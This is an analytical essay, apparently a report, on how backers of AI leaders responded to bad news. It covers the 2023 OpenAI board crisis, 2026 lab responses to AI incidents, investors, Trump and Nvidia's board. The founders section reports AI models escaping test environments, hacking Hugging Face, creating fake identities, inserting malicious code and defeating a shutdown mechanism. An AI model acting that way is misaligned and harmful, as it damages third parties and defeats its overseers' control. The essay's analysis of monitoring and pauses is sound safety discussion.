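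Nadella's explanation of the charges is harder to defend. Unable to get a clear answer from the directors, he suggested that jealousy or miscommunication might lie behind the dismissal, and he called the affair "amateur city". The lack of a clear answer was a reason to withhold judgement about Altman, but it did not make an innocent explanation more likely. Nadella could have hired the engineers without taking a view on the charges. Instead, he and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates to join OpenAI's board if Altman returned, and vetoed at least two. Nadella described these as suggestions, and OpenAI's present chairman, Bret Taylor, said that the outgoing board formally made the appointments. Asked about the candidates' backgrounds, Nadella said he had proposed mostly business leaders because "I didn't think the challenge was safety". Microsoft helped to shape the board that would oversee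 Altman before it knew whether the charges against him were true.

Toner, one of the existing directors, testified that Microsoft's offer also "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said it made the employees' threats to leave more credible, which gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

The directors could have reversed their decision without changing their opinion of Altman. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they valued OpenAI at 100 under a trustworthy new leader, 60 under Altman, and 20 if its staff left for Microsoft. If they thought there was a 70% chance that the staff would stay without Altman, keeping him out was worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20, or 76, which is more than 60, so they should have kept him out. If Microsoft's job offer reduced that chance to 30%, keeping him out was worth only 44, and they should have taken him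 back.

The answer depends heavily on the value of the worst outcome, which the directors disagreed about. Sutskever recalled executives warning at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever said his own answer at that moment was "definitely" no. In the invented example, anyone who valued a ruined OpenAI at more than 60 would have kept Altman out whatever the staff did. But Microsoft's offer weakened that position too, because if the staff moved together, the work would presumably continue at a company the nonprofit did not control.

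Looking for an alternative, the directors held a call over the weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

### Ilya Sutskever's reversal

Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year and had waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". According to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023), Sutskever said publicly three days after the vote that he "deeply regrets" his part in it and threatened to quit unless the board resigned. He then voted to reinstate Altman.

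At the trial he said he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he described his change of side as "a Hail Mary". He did not say that he had come to trust Altman, and he still thought an environment where executives lack correct information was the wrong place to pursue a grand goal. He had given up the decision within days, which is unusual for somebody who had just put the opinion behind it in writing at such length, but he kept that opinion for years.

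Sutskever also had a much older commitment to the company itself. "I felt like I put my life into it," he told the court. That could be sunk-cost reasoning, or it could equally be affection for a company whose future was still valuable and under real threat. Money is another possible motive. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he put his stake at about $7 billion. He had testified in 2025 that, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he was not worried about losing his shares, though his lawyer would not let him say what they had been worth.

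Sutskever's testimony also showed weaknesses in the memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. In one section, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading her about whether a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought a new model needed an internal safety review. Sutskever never asked Kwon about this, and he did not speak to several other people the memo named as witnesses. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He now regards secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the safety-review episode, he said no.

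Screenshots chosen by one colleague are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent complaints. But Altman's own messages would be evidence no matter who passed them on, as long as nobody had left out messages that put them in a better light. The sensible next step would have been to investigate and let Altman reply. Sutskever himself called the process rushed, blamed the board's inexperience, and said the board had received poor legal advice.

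The weaknesses in the charges do not excuse the backers who defended Altman that weekend, because those backers did not know what the charges were. They could reasonably judge only that the directors had explained themselves badly.

### The employees

OpenAI's staff had more to lose than most investors and less time to think. Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI*, reports that 770 of them threatened to resign. Sutskever had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

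The 770 signatures are weak evidence that employees trusted Altman's honesty. Most signatories had no access to the memo, and they could see that the company might soon collapse. An employee who suspected the charges were true might still have signed to save their job, their shares or a project they believed in. Microsoft's promise made signing safer, and each new signature made it riskier for the remaining employees to stay behind. People also saw their colleagues signing, so the signatures weren't independent of each other.

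Staff were better placed than Nadella to know how Altman behaved at work. Some had worked with him for years and may have sincerely disbelieved the accusation, but we can't infer how many did from their collective threat to resign. An anonymous ballot on whether Altman was honest, with jobs guaranteed either way, would have been far better evidence.

### Vinod Khosla, Ron Conway and Brian Chesky

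Vinod Khosla, who describes himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, published the strongest criticism of the board. Soon after Altman's dismissal, he wrote in an opinion article for The Information that the board had set back the promise of AI. He mocked a director's job title, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people worried about advanced AI), and warned that free doctors and tutors for everyone were at stake. The article disclosed his firm's investment in OpenAI.

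Khosla acknowledged that "things can go wrong, and abuse happens", but argued that the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones. That may be true on average, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular founder is a good one, and it could be used to defend nearly any founder against nearly any charge. An investor who reasons this way has no obvious point at which to stop supporting a founder, which fits escalation. But Khosla presented the episode as an example of his existing belief that the wrong boards damage companies. If he held that belief before he invested, he was applying it here rather than inventing an excuse. He also had a financial interest in supporting Altman, so his words alone aren't enough to tell whether escalation, an earlier belief or financial interest explains his response.

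Ron Conway, the venture capitalist who founded SV Angel, and Brian Chesky, chief executive of the home-rental company Airbnb, helped Altman privately. Altman later wrote that they had "worked around the clock for days" and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without them. He had first thought of starting another AI company with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had left with him, but they helped talk him out of it. Chesky told him to fight back at least a little more, and used his friendship with Emmett Shear, whom the board had made interim chief executive, to broker conversations about Altman's return.

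Chesky said in a June 2024 interview that Altman had focused on OpenAI instead of himself, "and that made me want to fight for him". They had been friends for more than a decade, and Altman had mentored Chesky in 2009. This looks more like loyalty than escalation. Chesky had known Altman closely for years, so he had real evidence about his character, but it came from how Altman treated a friend. The directors complained about how Altman treated the people who were supposed to supervise him, and someone who is generous to friends can still be evasive with supervisors. The research on European venture capital gives some reason to be wary of judgements formed this close up.

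Conway's reasons are harder to know because the account of his help comes from Altman, who was grateful for it. Conway may have helped because he believed in Altman, wanted to save a valuable company, or was simply good at handling this kind of crisis.

### Paul Graham and Y Combinator

Paul Graham vouched for Altman before OpenAI existed. He co-founded Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, and chose Altman to succeed him as its president. In *Sam Altman for President*, Graham (2014) called Altman "fearsomely effective and yet fundamentally benevolent" and said that recruiting him had taken more than a year. Graham endorsed Altman's character as well as his competence, which makes the endorsement harder to take back without looking hypocritical.

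Altman left Y Combinator in 2019, and accounts of his departure conflict. The Washington Post reported in November 2023, citing unnamed people, that Graham had flown from Britain to San Francisco to fire him. Sutskever's memo also claimed that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for behaviour like that at OpenAI. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with anyone else. In May 2024 Graham wrote on X that Y Combinator had not fired Altman. Graham said that once OpenAI was going to have a for-profit arm led by Altman, his wife and co-founder, Jessica Livingston, told Altman to choose between the two jobs, and he chose OpenAI. These accounts give different reasons, but in all of them Y Combinator's founders would not let Altman carry on as he was.

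Graham returned to the subject in 2026, after The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman's trustworthiness. The technology writer Gruber noticed that Graham insisted Y Combinator had neither removed Altman nor wanted him to leave, but did not say that Altman was honest. Gruber thought Graham was "dancing around the core question". Perhaps he was, but he may only have wanted to correct a story about his own company. He had not said that he had lost confidence in Altman. Even on Gruber's reading, Graham was defending a narrower claim than he had in 2014, whereas escalation would normally lead someone to defend more.

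One unnamed source also told Gruber that Y Combinator owned about 0.6% of OpenAI, which would be worth over $5 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Gruber said Graham personally had billions at stake, but his figure is for Y Combinator as a whole, and he gives none for Graham's share. He still has a strong case for disclosure, because readers who see Graham quoted as a character witness would want to know that he may profit from OpenAI's success. That interest cannot explain what Graham wrote in 2014, since OpenAI did not exist until 2015.

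### Elon Musk

Musk, who helped create OpenAI, did turn against it. He gave it $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and later accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. He testified that Altman had reassured him it would remain a nonprofit. When he learned of Microsoft's investment, he texted Altman something like "What the hell is going on?", and he turned down an offer of shares because "it felt like a bribe", according to Michigan Public's *In court, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI of trying to 'have your cake and eat it, too'* (2026).

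Elon Musk's change of mind about OpenAI isn't automatically better evidence than another backer's loyalty. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that in 2017 the founders discussed a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would have held a majority interest and chosen four of the 12 directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had one seat each. Musk told the jury that his majority was meant to shrink quickly, but the others did not want him in control. After leaving, he founded xAI, which competes with OpenAI. Altman testified that xAI tried to poach OpenAI's staff, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). In 2025 Musk offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI.

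Musk can run a for-profit company and still object, as a donor, when a charity becomes one. His complaint about control is less consistent. He asked the jury whether they wanted Microsoft controlling artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of thinking), but he had once sought control of OpenAI, which was trying to build it. His accusations may still be true, but as a rival he had reason to make them either way.

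The trial did not settle the charges against Altman. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a unanimous advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that the jury therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of the charity's trust, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him, as OpenAI argued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). She was referring to evidence about the timing. The jury was not asked to decide whether Altman was honest, so the verdict does not support backers who cite it as proof that he was.

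Musk announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). In June a different judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former engineer to take them, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In September Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, settled a competition lawsuit with Apple over the use of ChatGPT on the iPhone but continued its claims against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

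Musk could also be escalating his commitment to fighting OpenAI, since he has kept suing after losing twice. But a lawsuit with poor odds can be worth its cost to a competitor if it distracts the other side or makes its investors nervous, and the settlement with Apple suggests that Musk's company can drop a claim when it wants to.

### The outside review and later support

After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board, made up of Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and did not arise from concerns about product safety. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

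Backers could fairly cite the WilmerHale review as a reason to stay. It was the first inquiry by people who had taken no part in the dismissal, and unlike the old board, WilmerHale interviewed many of those involved, including Sutskever. But the review accepted that the board was entitled to remove Altman and found only that it did not have to, which leaves open whether he misled the board. OpenAI released its own summary but not the underlying evidence, so outsiders could not check the conclusion. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence but was too far removed to judge the integrity of the investigation.

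As time goes on, a lack of information explains less of the backers' support. By May 2026 the memo's main accusations were public, and Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever had all testified. When Nadella was asked about the weekend again, he still called it amateurish. That is a reasonable description of the process even if every charge was true, so we can't infer much from it about what he now thinks of Altman.

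Taylor's evidence is more informative. He testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members" and had stayed out of approving a deal with Reddit, in which Altman held shares. Taylor had no part in Altman's original appointment and had supervised him for more than two years, so he was in a good position to notice dishonesty. But he joined a board whose first task was to make Altman's return work, and admitting now that Altman had deceived the board would reflect badly on Taylor too. Taylor also praised OpenAI's growth, which had exceeded his expectations. Growth is a good reason for an investor to stay, but the old directors' complaints were not about growth.

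## How have AI founders responded to evidence of danger from their own systems?

In 2026, models built by the founders' own companies broke out of safety tests and attacked real targets. The founders did not deny that this was dangerous. They slowed some of their work for a few weeks but kept building, and the main defence of that choice is an argument about competition.

### "Someone else would build it"

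The argument has three premises:

1. Other people will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. The world is safer with a careful developer at the front than a careless one.
3. A company can stay at the front only by building the most powerful systems itself.

If all three are true, a careful developer that stops makes the world more dangerous.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and that a company like Anthropic could lower the overall risk by example. When one of Anthropic's safety practices attracts a new hire, he asks them to mention this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

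The first premise is plausible if only one company stops. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". But if every company continues because the others do, they could all slow down together. The premise also leaves out timing. If one company's withdrawal delayed a dangerous system by two years, the delay would be valuable even if someone else eventually built the system.

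China is the harder case because an agreement among American companies would not bind it. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In November he said American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Both statements can be true, since one is about chips and the other about models, but a lead that short in models leaves much less room to slow down.

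The events of 2026 weakened the second premise. In early August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that models it was testing for hacking ability had taken 19 unsanctioned actions. They had tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two involved an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's attention to safety evidently did not prevent this behaviour, although the count doesn't show that its model was worse, since the institute may have tested it more often. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic is more careful than its rivals but still not careful enough.

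Amodei concedes part of the objection to the third premise. He writes that his strategy works better for the leading company but also works to some extent from behind, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if only careless companies compete. A careful leader's example lowers it to 15%, but its products push everyone to move faster, which raises the risk by half, to 22.5%, so the world would have been safer without that company. If it had stayed in second place, its example might have lowered the risk only to 17.5%, but if the extra speed then raised that by just a tenth, the total would be about 19%. In this example, the risk is lowest when the careful company competes without leading.

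Nobody knows the real numbers, so it matters what evidence would change a founder's mind. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed that building AI safely was impossible. Impossibility would be very hard to prove, because a safe method could exist even if no company is likely to find it in time. Better evidence against the argument that a careful company should build AI would be that rivals don't copy its practices, that its models misbehave as often as theirs, or that it refuses to slow down when they offer to do the same. Its effect on the pace of the whole field matters too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

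### What the companies disclosed, and when

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI did not name. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (杨), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reported that researchers took about a week to notice. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the company already had tools for detecting what a model was trying to do but had not used them in this test because it had underestimated the model.

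That admission is unusually frank, and OpenAI changed its practice afterwards. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and that OpenAI estimates it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. That added cost suggests OpenAI wanted to do more than look responsible, which it could have done for less.

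Despite the improvements, another OpenAI model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, and its shutdown mechanism failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI again paused training and published an incident report. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it. The company said it was still working towards fully rigorous documentation of the kind that aviation uses.

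Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models during safety tests in July. The UK AI Security Institute itself published the 19 actions in the British test.

### The warnings of September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and that "neither company is acting responsibly". He wrote that they were racing to build AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". He also said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen the posts within two days.

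Anthropic agreed with much of Coxon's criticism. Evan Hubinger leads its research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *I Agree With Jacob* that Hubinger put the risk of human extinction this decade at more than 10%, and that Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

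On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of AI agents could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet. He wrote that every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to them, rather than treat it as only OpenAI's problem.

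He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. But outside evaluators don't slow development by themselves, and Umoh pointed out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits on speed depended on other companies joining.

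Altman agreed the same day. In an interview with Fortune, he argued for pacing AI development, accepted that AI could escape human control and suggested that the leading companies were discussing joint action. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind had also agreed by that night, but that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier.

These replies cast doubt on the first premise. If the heads of four leading companies all want to slow down, none of them can simply treat the others' determination to race as fixed. The problem becomes trust, because each company needs to know that the others really have slowed. Amodei's first step addresses that directly, and he says some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

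Amodei's motives also drew criticism. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement that held every company to the same pace would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. Quartz reported that Amodei himself, in a January essay, had described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap". A proposal that serves the proposer's interests is weaker evidence of a change of heart than one that hurts them, though neither point shows that Amodei was insincere.

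David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also left in early October. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error" but that this approach no longer worked. He thought his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but he also thought that a company sprinting "from one launch to the next" was not careful enough. He argued that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop a single mistake from causing a disaster.

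OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). In the same week, it shelved a launch of its Astra model, which had failed the company's own safety tests. This shows that OpenAI would stop a launch, but it doesn't refute Robinson. Catching a dangerous model at the last check is valuable, but he was asking for a company that relies on that check less often.

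### How much did they slow down?

OpenAI's August pause was real but shorter and narrower than some headlines suggested. On 7 August the company said it would slow development of Astra, which might be dangerously good at hacking, because its safety policy required this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its models for that reason. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

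OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for caution. The company had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from trial and reward, for two weeks. It then resumed smaller runs but kept its "largest planned" one on hold. OpenAI later wrote that it had restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Because OpenAI first described the run as "planned" and later said it had "restarted" it, it is unclear how much of the run it had completed before the pause.

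刘 reports that some online commentators doubted the stated reason. They asked how anyone outside the company could check its new safeguards, and suggested that a safety pause might become an excuse for a training run that was going badly. But OpenAI had commercial reasons not to slow down. Its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and its revenue was well behind Anthropic's.

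On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees had moved from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

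As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a computer model to estimate what these steps would achieve. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives.

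| Step | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pretraining six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than the model's. The waiting-period estimates assume that the wait applies the whole time AI is speeding up its own development. Both sets of figures depend on the same uncertain model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

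Amodei defended the six weeks as "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right that this is a lot for Anthropic to give up, but Lifland is right that the public gains only a few days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and even 37 days is only a tenth of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

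### Escalation or a consistent view of competition?

People who escalate their commitment usually play down bad news, but the founders did not. Amodei described the Hugging Face attack as more alarming than its limited damage suggested, and Altman accepted that people could lose control of AI. Their standards also became stricter after the bad news, at some sacrifice to their companies, whereas escalation would normally make them looser. Both men asked for limits on their own industry, as someone would if he sincerely believed that competition prevented him from slowing down alone. However, asking for limits requires little sacrifice until a government agrees to impose them.

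Amodei also changed his mind. He now says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers, while current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The reason is coherent, but he gave it in 2026, and it would carry more weight if he had said in 2023 what kind of model would justify slowing down. Without a criterion set in advance, a developer can keep postponing a slowdown until it is too late.

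The founders' stake in their companies could still bias their view of whether those companies reduce the danger. A founder who thinks there is a serious risk of catastrophe can keep building with a clear conscience only if he believes his company reduces that risk. He has spent years and staked his reputation on that belief, which is almost impossible to check. Amodei writes that Anthropic's "track record validates the overall strategy", but he is judging his own company, as Maya would be if she graded the founder she had picked. He could be realistic about AI's dangers and still greatly overestimate how much Anthropic reduces them.

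People with less to defend disagree about how to respond to the danger. Lifland wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments seek an international deal. But if China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, so he accepts part of the competition argument. Coxon and Robinson left jobs inside the companies, but they are not neutral judges either, because the people who disagree most are the most likely to leave. Umoh also notes that the longer people work on something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to separate principle from a wish for absolution.

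On this evidence, the founders' consistent view of competition explains their public conduct better than escalation does, at least where the danger itself is concerned. It explains less well why a company that fears catastrophe within a year would offer to wait only 14 days, unless waiting even slightly longer would make it lose its place at the front. A sincere belief about competition also doesn't make the risk acceptable to the people who would bear it. If rivals accepted a limit that outsiders could verify, a founder who had kept going only because of competition should slow down much further, while one who was escalating would probably find a new reason to continue.

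## How have investors, politicians and researchers responded after backing AI?

Backers can sell their shares, change a law or say that they were wrong, though most cannot pause a training run. Selling shares or changing a law requires no admission of error, so a backer can change course without retracting earlier praise.

### Investors and warnings of catastrophe

In September 2026, Anthropic employees publicly warned that AI could destroy humanity. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked people in finance whether they cared. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, said "No" and explained that the end of civilisation doesn't usually come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. The investor Paul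 Kedrosky said opinion was divided. Some investors feared that the alarm would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their own holdings.

Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried about smaller failures. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. An AI company could lose money the same way if its model attacked a customer.

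These answers may be alarming, but they don't show escalation, because Sarma's job is to judge whether companies will repay their debts, and he had not vouched for anyone's safety record. The investors who could be escalating are those who bought into Anthropic because it promised to be careful. If they now say safety was never the point, they have changed their standard to suit the investment.

An investor can also take the warnings seriously and still have no financial reason to sell. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that AI destroys everything she owns. If it doesn't, she expects AI shares to return 20% and a supermarket's shares 10%. On average, $100 in AI shares will then be worth $114 (0.95 × 120), and $100 in the supermarket's shares $104.50 (0.95 × 110). The danger reduces both amounts by the same proportion, so she would prefer AI shares whether the chance of disaster were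 zero, 5% or 50%. High share prices therefore don't show that investors consider AI safe.

Her reasoning resembles the founders' claim that someone else would build AI if they didn't, and it has the same weakness. If she sells, another investor will buy, but investors acting together could set conditions on the money that the largest systems require. They have not done so, and might not have even if none of them had a past decision to defend.

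AI shares fell during September and again in November. Pandey (2026), in *AI's four colliding crises*, reported on 14 November that Anthropic's projected valuation was roughly $600 billion below what investors had imagined a few months earlier. Investors therefore responded to bad news, but Pandey links the lower valuation to doubts about whether the industry's spending would pay off, and treats safety as a separate crisis. Much of the lower estimate may also reflect the views of people who had not yet bought Anthropic shares and so had no earlier purchase to justify. A better test would be whether existing shareholders cut their estimates by as much.

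### Can a politician reverse a position without withdrawing it?

In mid-September 2026, President Donald Trump dismissed AI risk as a "hoax". He also called Jensen Huang from the stage, a public show of favour to a chief executive who had just opposed slowing AI development. On 29 September, Trump announced that the heads of leading AI companies had agreed to a voluntary safety accord.

A safety accord would have little purpose if the risk were a hoax. Trump may have changed his mind after an OpenAI model escaped from its training environment on 20 September, between the two statements. He may also have wanted to reassure voters before the November elections, or preferred a voluntary agreement to a law. The accord binds nobody, so he could easily have announced it while still thinking the danger was imaginary, which makes the announcement weak evidence of a new belief.

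A politician can therefore reverse a position in practice without withdrawing it, which appeals to leaders who don't want to look inconsistent. Kreps and colleagues found that audiences tend to see hypocrisy when leaders abandon a moral stance. Audiences are less likely to notice the change if the leader never mentions the old stance. A silent reversal may be the best the public can get if the leader would otherwise not change course at all.

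Changing course quietly also has drawbacks. Suppose Maya praises her founder to a reporter and later quietly pays for an independent inspection of the robots' stop buttons. The workers are safer, but the pension fund that relied on her praise still believes it. The founder can also point to her praise when he wants the inspections to end. Similarly, an official who has to enforce a safety accord may wonder whether the president still thinks the danger is a hoax.

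Trump's statements about Huang changed even faster in November. When Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy became public, Trump called him "an honourable guy", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia board preparing to oust CEO Jensen Huang after extramarital affairs* (2026). That same week, Trump said the FBI was investigating Huang's ties to her, CBS News reported. On the day Huang resigned, Trump wanted Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, to replace him. By 15 November, Trump was open to Huang's return, according to the timeline in The New Indian Express' *AI and spies*.

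Trump's administration became stricter about Nvidia's chips. On 16 November it announced that data centres anywhere in the world would need an American licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Trump's praise for Huang was evidently a poor guide to his government's policy, although the new rules addressed rivalry with China rather than the danger of AI itself.

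Officials also argued about who had ignored the earlier warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of steering Nvidia chips to China. He said several other departments had supported blacklisting it "for months". Commerce officials might have delayed because they had championed chip exports and didn't want to admit a mistake. They might also have found the evidence thin. Bessent, for his part, had an interest in blaming another department. Congress summoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to answer questions.

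Elections can replace politicians who will not change their minds. Pandey reports that voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November and removed several incumbents linked to such projects. Democrats, who won control of Congress, were planning many AI bills. A new majority has fewer old promises to defend, just as new bank executives have less reason to defend bad loans they inherited. It also has a partisan reason to find fault with its predecessors, so stricter AI policy would not prove that they had been escalating their commitment.

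### Three decisions by Nvidia's board

Nvidia's board changed its position on Huang twice in 15 days. The allegations concerned his conduct and American security, not the danger of AI systems, but the board's response shows how a board treats bad news about a leader many people think is irreplaceable.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October | The New York Times reports that Chinese intelligence targeted Huang | |
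| 8 November | The board opens an investigation and declares its confidence in Huang | Fall by up to 8% the next day |
| 11 November | Newspapers report a second relationship and the board's plan to remove him | Fall by about 8% after hours |
| 12 November | Nvidia announces Huang's resignation | Fall by up to a further 10% |
| 23 November | The board unanimously reinstates him | Rise sharply |

The first report centred on Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. She became managing director of Megaspeed in 2023, according to CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal*. Television cameras filmed her at a dinner that Jensen Huang hosted in Taipei in May 2025, as a picture in BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled in a China chip and spy* (2026) shows. YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) cites people briefed on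 American intelligence assessments as saying that officials had concluded by 2025 that she was passing information to the Chinese government.

China's foreign ministry called the allegations "entirely baseless". Jensen Huang denied giving away secrets and said he did not believe the woman accused of spying was a spy. Other news reports have also questioned the claim, according to *Push to reinstate Jensen Huang tests superstar tech CEO accountability* (Fried, 2026). Megaspeed said she had left more than a year earlier and that it was checking whether it had complied with export controls.

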